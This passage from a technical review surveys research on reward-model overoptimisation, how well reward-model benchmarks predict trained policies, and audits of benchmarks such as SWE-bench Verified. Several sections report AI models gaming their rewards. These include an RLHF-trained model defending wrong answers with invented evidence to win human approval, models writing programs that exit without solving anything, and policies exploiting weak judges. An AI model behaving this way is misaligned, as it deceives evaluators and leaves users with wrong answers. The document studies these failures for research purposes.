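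In the same experiments, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so its effect was much like stopping training early. The researchers note that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also required far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so two policies at equal divergence may have undergone very different amounts of optimisation.

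The decline also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score and finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. The gap between score and quality can also appear without any change to the model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which a revised prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. This raised the pass rate for one of the judge's criteria from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

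### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the developer learns about them only by comparing pairs. They prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

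√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is much smaller than ln M, the policy can't make full use of the data. If it is much larger, the policy moves further than the data can guide it. So the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and data has steeply diminishing returns. When data is the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent.

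To test the formula, they used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, applied best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 draws, and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, curves based on √(ln M) and ln M explained the variation in these peaks about equally well, at 99.2 and 99.0 percent, while a curve based on M explained only 57.1 percent. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better than ln M when the labels were free of noise.

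The experiment therefore supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth more firmly than it supports the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues increased the data only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so their results don't show the effect of more labels per prompt. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training policies. This approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning but leaves out any problems that arise in actual training.

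### What ensembles fix

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, using the lowest score or the penalty led to no overoptimisation, but using the simple average still did when a quarter of the labels were noisy.

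Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious methods reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. If the penalty works as Gao and colleagues found, it may have helped only by stopping the policy before the gold score declined. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduces the rise and fall of the gold score with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold scorer. There, one reward model with three output layers limited the fall about as well as three separate models and used fewer computing resources.

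An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate this for a simple case in which m equally good models score two possible answers. Each model's evidence for the right answer varies from question to question, with variance σ² and mean 1, and η is the correlation between any two models. The accuracy of the combined models then depends on

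m / (σ² × (1 + η × (m − 1)))

Suppose σ² is 1, so each model alone is right 84 percent of the time. Four models with independent errors are together right 98 percent of the time. If η is 0.5, four models are right only 90 percent of the time, and adding more models cannot raise this above 92 percent.

Reward models trained on the same preferences are likely to make correlated mistakes. If raters tend to favour confident answers, every model in an ensemble can learn to score those answers too highly, and the error won't show up as a difference between their scores. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) cites Eisenstein and colleagues' work on ensembles for the point that an ensemble reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because its members share systematic errors.

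### When human approval is the wrong target

In Gao and colleagues' design, the labels are right by definition, because the gold scorer supplies them. They point out that real labels can also differ from what people actually want, and that their experiment can't detect this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested it by keeping three quantities apart: the reward used in training, the approval of human evaluators, and whether the answer was correct. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

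One task was to answer a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. Three to five people with no time limit had decided which option was correct. Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning in two separate runs. One run used a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments, and the other used one fitted to general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. They then hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and earned more when they were right. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

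The other task was programming. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest available unit tests (small checks that code gives the expected output). A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

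Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | Error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this question-answering task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Two simplest unit tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

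An error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than random guessing. The evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often after the model was trained than before. On questions that the model got wrong both times, approval rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with the task-specific reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with the general one. Wen and colleagues found from the evaluators' comments that the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

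Nobody designed these rewards to encourage deception. The two-test reward was crude, but its correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between one evaluator's verdicts and another's (0.63). A developer who validated it against human verdicts would have judged it close to the best achievable. The full set of tests had a lower correlation with human verdicts (0.49) because the evaluators were missing errors.

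A common remedy is to collect fresh human preferences during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting a reinforcement learning run into k such rounds raises the final gold reward by β × d × ln k. But the calculation assumes the new labels are correct. Evaluators like those in Wen and colleagues' study would mark most of the trained model's wrong answers as right, at least on the questions it got wrong both times, and the new reward model would learn to do the same.

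The evaluators worked under tight time limits and the models were small, so the effect may differ in size with careful experts or current systems. The experiment does show that approval can diverge from correctness under ordinary training methods.

### Rubric rewards and stronger judges

For open-ended tasks such as medical questions, developers increasingly use rubric rewards. Each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, a model-based judge checks the response against each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the response passes only the first two, the reward is 0.8. A rubric states explicitly what earns reward, but the judge can still misapply it.

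In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They also had a panel of three frontier models from different developers apply the same rubrics to the same responses. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed with it on 92 percent of both.

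With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the judge had just begun to pass. With the weak judge, this rate rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

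These shares could rise without any active exploitation. A judge that makes random errors will newly pass some criteria at every check even if the responses haven't changed, and these errors make up more of the new passes once real improvement stops. But random errors would also remove passes, so they can't explain why the weak judge's overall reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of health conversations, also support Mahmoud and colleagues' interpretation. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

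Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak judge made about seven times as many. They passed responses that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that were not in the response, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. Training led to more of these mistakes but no new kinds.

A better judge also can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges favoured the trained model when they compared responses using the rubric, but favoured the model as it was before training when they had no rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. In Messick's terms, the rubrics underrepresented the construct, because they mostly rewarded the presence of content and had few criteria for errors or padding.

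Running a frontier panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable it finds those responses without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. A developer could use the measure to decide when to stop training, but it would miss anything the rubric omits.

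### Several rewards at once

Developers often add a second reward for a property such as brevity or speed. Li and colleagues show that this can reduce correctness even when the correctness check is sound and brevity is a reasonable goal.

Their explanation is that one reward is usually easier to earn. Suppose a policy can either work a problem through or guess. Working it through gives a correct answer 91 percent of the time and a short answer 10 percent of the time. A guess is always short but is correct 10 percent of the time. If a correct answer and a short answer each earn one point, working the problem through averages 1.01 points and guessing averages 1.10, so training favours guessing. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of a common training algorithm, if the rule for combining rewards treats them equally, the policy ends up guessing however it behaved at the start.

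Reducing the weight on brevity helps only on some problems. With half a point for brevity, working the problem through scores 0.96 and guessing scores 0.60. But on a harder problem, where working it through gives a correct answer only 37 percent of the time, guessing again scores higher, at 0.60 to 0.42. This is consistent with their experiments, where a smaller weight delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

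In one example, the task was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. A model trained only on correctness gave the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens, just over the 200-token limit for the brevity reward. A model trained on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards gave the wrong answer, 1, in eight tokens. With an added reward for fast programs, some models learned to write programs that exited immediately without solving anything.

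Li and colleagues' remedy is to give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. In the first example, guessing then averages 0.20 points, while working out the answer still averages 1.01. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 58.1 percent of maths problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0 percent when they simply added the rewards. Its responses were also 44 percent shorter than after training on correctness alone. Each individual score in these experiments was correct, but the developers mistakenly treated the sum as a measure of what they wanted.

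### Errors that the gold scorer shares

A gold scorer is also a model, so its mistakes are treated as the truth. One of Gao and colleagues' sample prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten draws, best-of-n sampling chose "A sponge", which the gold scorer rated 0.48. With 100 draws, it chose an answer about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold scorer rated 0.55, higher than the sponge, although a person who knew the riddle would have seen that the answer was wrong.

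If the proxy and the gold scorer share an error, optimising against the proxy can raise both scores, and the experiment does not detect the harm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated. Their reward models had the same architecture, and they trained the proxies directly on the gold scorer's labels.

Using judges from several developers makes shared errors less likely. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that their panel members' agreement with human graders was within the range of agreement between human graders. That is reassuring for ordinary responses, but training pushes responses towards whatever the judges get wrong.

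*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares a training judge with a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps. The method checks only whether the gap between their scores grows, not how large it is, because a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap grow. But many biases depend on the response. If both judges favour longer answers and training makes answers longer, both scores will rise and the gap may not grow.

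Researchers can also introduce errors deliberately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add known biases to a judge to observe when the policy begins to exploit them and to test whether a detector can identify the exploitation. This lets them know where the judge is wrong, but an artificial bias may be easier to find than a natural one.

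Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem most directly, since an answer key doesn't share a reward model's bias toward long or confident answers. The results from Wen and colleagues and from Li and colleagues are therefore more convincing than a fall in another model's score. But the checks are narrow. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that training against a metric like GSM8K's, which checks only the final answer, can encourage a model to guess and invent its reasoning. Similarly, even a set of 34 unit tests can miss faults in code. There is also no answer key for the tasks where developers most need reward models, such as giving advice.

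## Studies of whether reward-model scores predict trained models

The surest way to choose between reward models is to train a policy with each one and compare the results. Because every training run is expensive, many developers rely on a test set instead. RewardBench, a widely used test set that Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, has about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. It ranks reward models by how often they score the better response higher.

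Choosing a reward model by its accuracy assumes that accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. This is a claim about criterion validity, so researchers can test it directly by optimising policies against many reward models and checking whether the more accurate models produce better policies.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same preference data but flipping a different share of the labels for each. As in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they treated one reward model as the true reward, or gold model, and the others as proxies. They repeated this with each of the ten as the gold model, which gave 90 pairings.

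For each pairing, they measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model about RewardBench's response pairs. They also optimised a policy against the proxy, first by best-of-n sampling with 1,280 draws and then by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured the result with what they call the normalised drop ratio:

(J(proxy policy) − J(starting policy)) / (J(gold policy) − J(starting policy))

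J is a policy's average gold score, and the gold policy comes from optimising directly against the gold model with the same settings. Suppose the starting policy scores 2, the gold policy 4 and the proxy policy 3.5. The ratio is (3.5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.75, so the proxy policy achieved three quarters of the gold policy's gain. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. If the proxy policy had ended at 1.5, below where it started, the ratio would be −0.25.

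Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this ratio under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO. Spearman's coefficient compares two rank orders and is 1 when they are identical. Wen, Lou and colleagues also averaged the reciprocal of the rank that the most accurate proxy's policy held among the nine. This average would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always gave the best policy and 0.5 if it always gave the second best. It was 0.63 for best-of-n sampling and 0.52 for PPO, while a random choice would give about 0.31.

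Accuracy is therefore informative but far from decisive, and the PPO figure is uncertain. In an appendix, Wen, Lou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 for the same reward models with the same KL penalty of zero. The 90 pairings also all come from ten reward models, so they are not 90 independent results.

### Equal accuracy, unequal regret

If a reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine how much of the policy's proxy reward was real. Wen, Lou and colleagues calculate this relationship numerically, but it also has a simple exact form:

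real share of the proxy reward = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

Training against a reward model with 60 percent accuracy would yield about 10 percent of the reward its scores predict, and training against one with 90 percent accuracy would yield about 90 percent.

Not all the measured results followed this curve. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n selection grew stronger, but with another it fell clearly for nearly every proxy, including proxies with similar accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that errors other than independent noise were responsible.

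Their charts show a simpler reason why accuracy can't be enough. Agreement between two reward models is the same in both directions, so if A orders 80 percent of pairs the same way as B, then B orders 80 percent the same way as A. Regret can differ by direction. A policy trained on A and scored by B may keep most of the possible gain, while one trained on B and scored by A loses much of it. The charts show this asymmetry, with more extreme values under PPO.

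Flipped labels are also an artificial source of error. When Wen, Lou and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data, accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well than when they varied the size of the reward model. Real reward models usually differ in their data, so the correlation of 0.75 may be too high an estimate for a developer choosing among public ones.

### More responses per prompt

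Test sets with more than two responses per prompt are somewhat more predictive. Five responses give ten pairs to compare, which test whether a reward model can rank responses across a range of quality. In Wen, Lou and colleagues' experiments, going from two responses to five raised the correlation between accuracy and the drop ratio from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the variation between their random samples of test responses.

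Labelling five responses per prompt also takes more work than labelling two, so they compared test sets with the same total number of responses. Having more responses per prompt and fewer prompts was generally better, although the advantage shrank as the test sets grew. They then fixed the number of pairwise comparisons that annotators would have to make, and simulated annotators who sometimes make mistakes. Extra responses per prompt still helped to predict best-of-n results, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage in predicting PPO results.

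Wen, Lou and colleagues measured calibration error by comparing the probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula with how often the reward model was right. This error correlated only weakly with best-of-n results (0.17) and hardly at all with PPO results (0.06).

### Four-way choice and six domains

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by comparing each correct response with three incorrect ones instead of one. This lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50 percent to 25 percent. A reward model that scores the correct response above each incorrect one 90 percent of the time would score it above all three only 73 percent of the time, if the comparisons are independent. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

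The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the topic of the question) and ties. The ties domain has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, with only small differences among the correct ones. About 70 percent of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. This matters because many earlier benchmarks took their prompts from the tests that researchers later used to judge the trained policy, so the two sets of scores could agree just because they shared prompts.

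Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. Each reward model's average result across these benchmarks was compared with its RewardBench 2 score, and the correlation was 0.87. They chose a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the responses. Stronger models got so many of the 16 responses right that it mattered little which one the reward model picked. The correlation may therefore be lower for models that already answer most questions correctly.

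They also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table groups the runs by how closely the reward model matched the policy and its training prompts.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
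| The same, but trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

In the first group, the benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points but the PPO results by only 1.2. The correlation between the two, calculated from Malik and colleagues' figures, is −0.26. Adding the three deliberately bad reward models raises it to 0.88. A high correlation may therefore show only that a benchmark separates terrible reward models from adequate ones. Psychologists call this restriction of range. For example, an entrance examination predicts grades less well among admitted students than it would among all applicants.

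The levelling-off may be partly due to how Malik and colleagues report their results. For each reward model, they tried several training settings and took the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) from any point in training. This hides any later decline, so two reward models with equal results in the table may differ in how soon overoptimisation begins.

The evidence for an effect of lineage is stronger. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17, built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, also gave the best result in best-of-16 sampling. Under PPO, however, it reached only 54.5, barely above the starting policy, and only two of the reward models trained on flipped preferences did worse. A reward model with the same training data and settings, but built from the Tulu model that served as the policy, scored 68.0 on the benchmark and reached 60.4 under PPO. The two lineages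 are fairly close, since both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with mismatched lineages using a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap.

The researchers do not establish why lineage matters so much. They find that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, but that effect seems too small to explain a six-point difference. A better benchmark of the same type probably wouldn't solve the problem. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at between 0.89 and 0.97 with those on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations, and none of the benchmarks predicted the drop from a lineage mismatch.

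### Why selection is easier to predict than training

Best-of-n sampling is almost the same task as RewardBench 2. A reward model picks the best of four responses in RewardBench 2 and the best of 16 in best-of-16 sampling. In both, only the order of the scores matters, and the responses come from a model that the reward model has not influenced.

Training also depends on the differences between scores. Razin and colleagues proved that a policy improves slowly when the reward model gives its responses nearly equal scores. As the policy improves, the reward model also has to distinguish good responses from very good ones, and a test set may contain few such pairs. Wen, Lou and colleagues found evidence of this when they built test sets from responses of different quality. Best-of-n results were easiest to predict from pairs of a middling and a poor response, and PPO results from pairs of a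 good and a middling response.

Reward models' accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. During PPO training, what the policy learns from one kind of prompt can affect its answers to another. Best-of-n sampling treats each prompt separately, so a reward model's error on a safety question cannot make an answer about algebra worse.

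If this explanation is right, keeping the policy closer to its starting point should make PPO more predictable. When Wen, Lou and colleagues raised the KL penalty from 0 to 0.05, the correlation with accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.67. But the two figures they report for a penalty of zero differ by 0.13, so some of the rise could be due to chance. At the higher penalty, the most accurate reward model was also less likely to produce the best policy.

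### Human votes as the criterion

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, judged trained models by human preferences, whereas the experiments with flipped labels used another reward model as the true reward and RewardBench 2 used mostly benchmark tasks. They selected nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and had each one score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They turned each reward model's scores into a set of preference pairs and used each set to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

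Among these nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with users' ratings of the trained models. Four of the nine produced a model that users rated slightly below the original Llama model, although the differences were within the margin of error. One of these four was the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The model trained with Athene-RM-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, received the second-highest user rating.

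Frick and colleagues then looked for a test that would have predicted the ratings. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 earlier votes from Chatbot Arena and a separate set of model responses to questions with checkable answers. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor, and correlations with the ratings reached 0.77. Whether a reward model ranked 20 language models in the same order as users did barely predicted the ratings. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted them better than its average accuracy, perhaps because training exploits the reward model's weaknesses.

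These findings are plausible but tentative. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95, which does not account for Frick and colleagues comparing many measures and reporting the best. The negative correlation for RewardBench is equally uncertain, and Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models with similar, high scores.

The training method may also have made prediction easier. Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs. The reward model judged only responses that the original Llama model had written, much as in best-of-n sampling, and never scored the policy's new responses. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

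### Style against substance

Accuracy can also mislead because the better response in a test pair is often longer or better formatted, so a reward model that merely prefers length will score well. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates correctness from style by presenting each correct and each incorrect response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt.

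A comparison counts as easy when the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy, was right in 89.0 percent of easy comparisons, 74.7 percent of normal ones and 46.6 percent of hard ones, which is below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

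In one of their examples, a question about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. The reward model would count as accurate on an ordinary test that paired the correct answer with the short wrong one.

It is less clear whether RM-Bench predicts trained policies better than RewardBench does. Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the results of PPO for four reward models and found a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They call the relationship strong in their abstract, but its p-value is 0.07. The reported p-values imply 12 data points, which matches four reward models in three task areas. With 12 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the RM-Bench correlation is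 about −0.03 to 0.85, which includes the RewardBench figure. They also used hard accuracy to predict results in mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, explaining that code responses tend to share one style. A different choice might have changed the correlation.

The evidence about style is more direct, though it also comes from only four reward models. Those that were less influenced by style in hard comparisons produced policies whose scores depended less on length and formatting.

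### Newer reward models

Later work has mostly found the same weakness in newer kinds of reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of several sizes. RewardBench scores tracked reward-model quality overall, but a higher-scoring reward model did not always produce a policy that did better on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to reward longer answers, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept length much more stable and gave the best ArenaHard results. The largest reward model in Frick and colleagues' experiment did worst, so size is probably a useful guide only among reward models built in the same way.

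Accuracy also seems to be a weak predictor for generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of their verdicts on three benchmarks had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policies. On one of the benchmarks, HelpSteer3, all the reward models scored between 73 and 76 percent, so restriction of range may again partly explain the low correlation. A score that also counted the quality of their reasons had a correlation of 0.95 on HelpSteer3. If other groups can reproduce that result, checking the reasons as well would predict policy quality much better than checking verdicts alone.

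*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of how an accurate reward model can fail. An 8-billion-parameter judge did well on a fixed test set but gave almost the same reward to all four responses in every group sampled from the policy. The training algorithm learns from reward differences within each group, so these rewards gave it little information. Training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose rewards differed more within groups, produced the best policy. The paper checked reward differences in only eight groups, but the result matches the prediction of Razin and colleagues' theory.

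*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes modifying the accuracy measure to weight each wrong ranking by how much harm it would do in training, since some errors are harmless or even helpful. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, this usually predicted how well trained policies performed better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports higher correlations with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks. This supports testing a reward model on the kind of preference it will have to judge, though the developers evaluated their own benchmark.

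The main finding holds for reward models from 2026, including types that did not exist in the original experiments. It is less certain for the largest policies. The policies had 8 billion parameters in the studies by Wen, Lou and colleagues, Malik and colleagues, and Frick and colleagues, and 13 billion in the study by Liu and colleagues. A frontier developer's policy may start with much better responses, which would make fine distinctions between good responses more important and a general accuracy score less informative.

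### Screening and ranking

The evidence supports using an accuracy benchmark to reject poor reward models. In Malik and colleagues' matched runs, every reward model that scored below 42 produced a worse policy than every one that scored 49.8 or more. That cut-off applies to their benchmark and training set-up, so another developer would need to find a new one. The score is also a reasonable guide for best-of-n sampling, as long as the model's responses vary enough in quality for the choice to matter.

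Malik and colleagues recommend taking the data and training method behind the top reward model on a public leaderboard and applying them to a model from the policy's own lineage. The evidence does not support using the top model itself to train a different policy. A developer could check how much each candidate reward model's scores vary across the policy's own responses, which takes little compute, and then run short training trials with the few candidates that remain. The developer would still have to judge the resulting policies, usually with benchmarks or model-based judges.

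## Audits of benchmark contents, scoring and claims

Auditors can read a benchmark's tasks, scoring rules and claims to find some of its faults before any model is tested on it. A reference answer may be wrong, the tasks may cover only the parts of a subject that are easy to collect, or the accompanying paper may claim more than the scores can support. Auditors also examine how developers run the benchmark, because even sound tasks can give a misleading score if the model has already seen the answers or the testing software fails.

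### What 445 benchmarks define, sample and claim

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened these and kept 522. A team of 29 experts then decided which ones to include and answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its metric and its claims.

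Most papers had only one main reviewer, so it matters whether another expert would have given the same answers. Bean and colleagues obtained a second review for a random sample of 46 papers and measured agreement with the Brennan-Prediger kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

Here q is the number of possible answers to a question, and 1/q is the agreement expected if both reviewers answered at random. The average kappa was 0.524, which for a yes-or-no question means two reviewers gave the same answer for about 76 percent of papers. The review's percentages are therefore approximate, probably more so for questions that call for judgement.

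The reviewers asked whether each benchmark has a clear definition of what it measures. They found a definition in 78.2 percent of the papers, but considered 47.8 percent of these definitions contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as harmlessness, has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41 percent of the benchmarks therefore have a widely agreed definition. A contested definition is still better than none, because readers can see which meaning the researchers chose.

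Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a question in plain language. About 41 percent use at least some constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Only 17.1 percent use any random sampling from a defined range of tasks, and 12.3 percent rely entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of relying on such datasets with AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

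Only 16.0 percent of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest, readers cannot easily tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

The reviewers found evidence of construct validity in 53.4 percent of the papers, but they applied a generous standard. For example, they counted researchers' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Fewer papers make specific comparisons: 35.2 percent compare the benchmark with others of the same kind, 32.4 percent with human performance, and 31.2 percent with a more realistic setting. This last comparison is the most useful for predicting how a model will perform in real use.

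The review counts every benchmark once, however many people use it, so its percentages describe what researchers publish rather than what developers rely on. Baack and colleagues (2026) instead study the benchmarks that developers highlight when they release models. Auditors have also checked the individual tasks in a few of the best-known benchmarks.

### Correct answers that fail the test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software problems. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Its change counts as correct if it passes tests that the original code failed, without breaking anything that worked before. The model does not see these tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and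 kept 500 as a cleaner version called SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which found many faults that the first had missed. OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent).

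In 49 of the problems, the tests required implementation details that were missing from the description. For example, the tests for one problem in the code checker Pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the description did not include that name, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality beyond what was described. The original fix for one problem in the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one. The other seven had various other faults.

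The 59.4 percent figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 problems, but even this minimum exceeds the earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent that the research organisation Epoch AI gives on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

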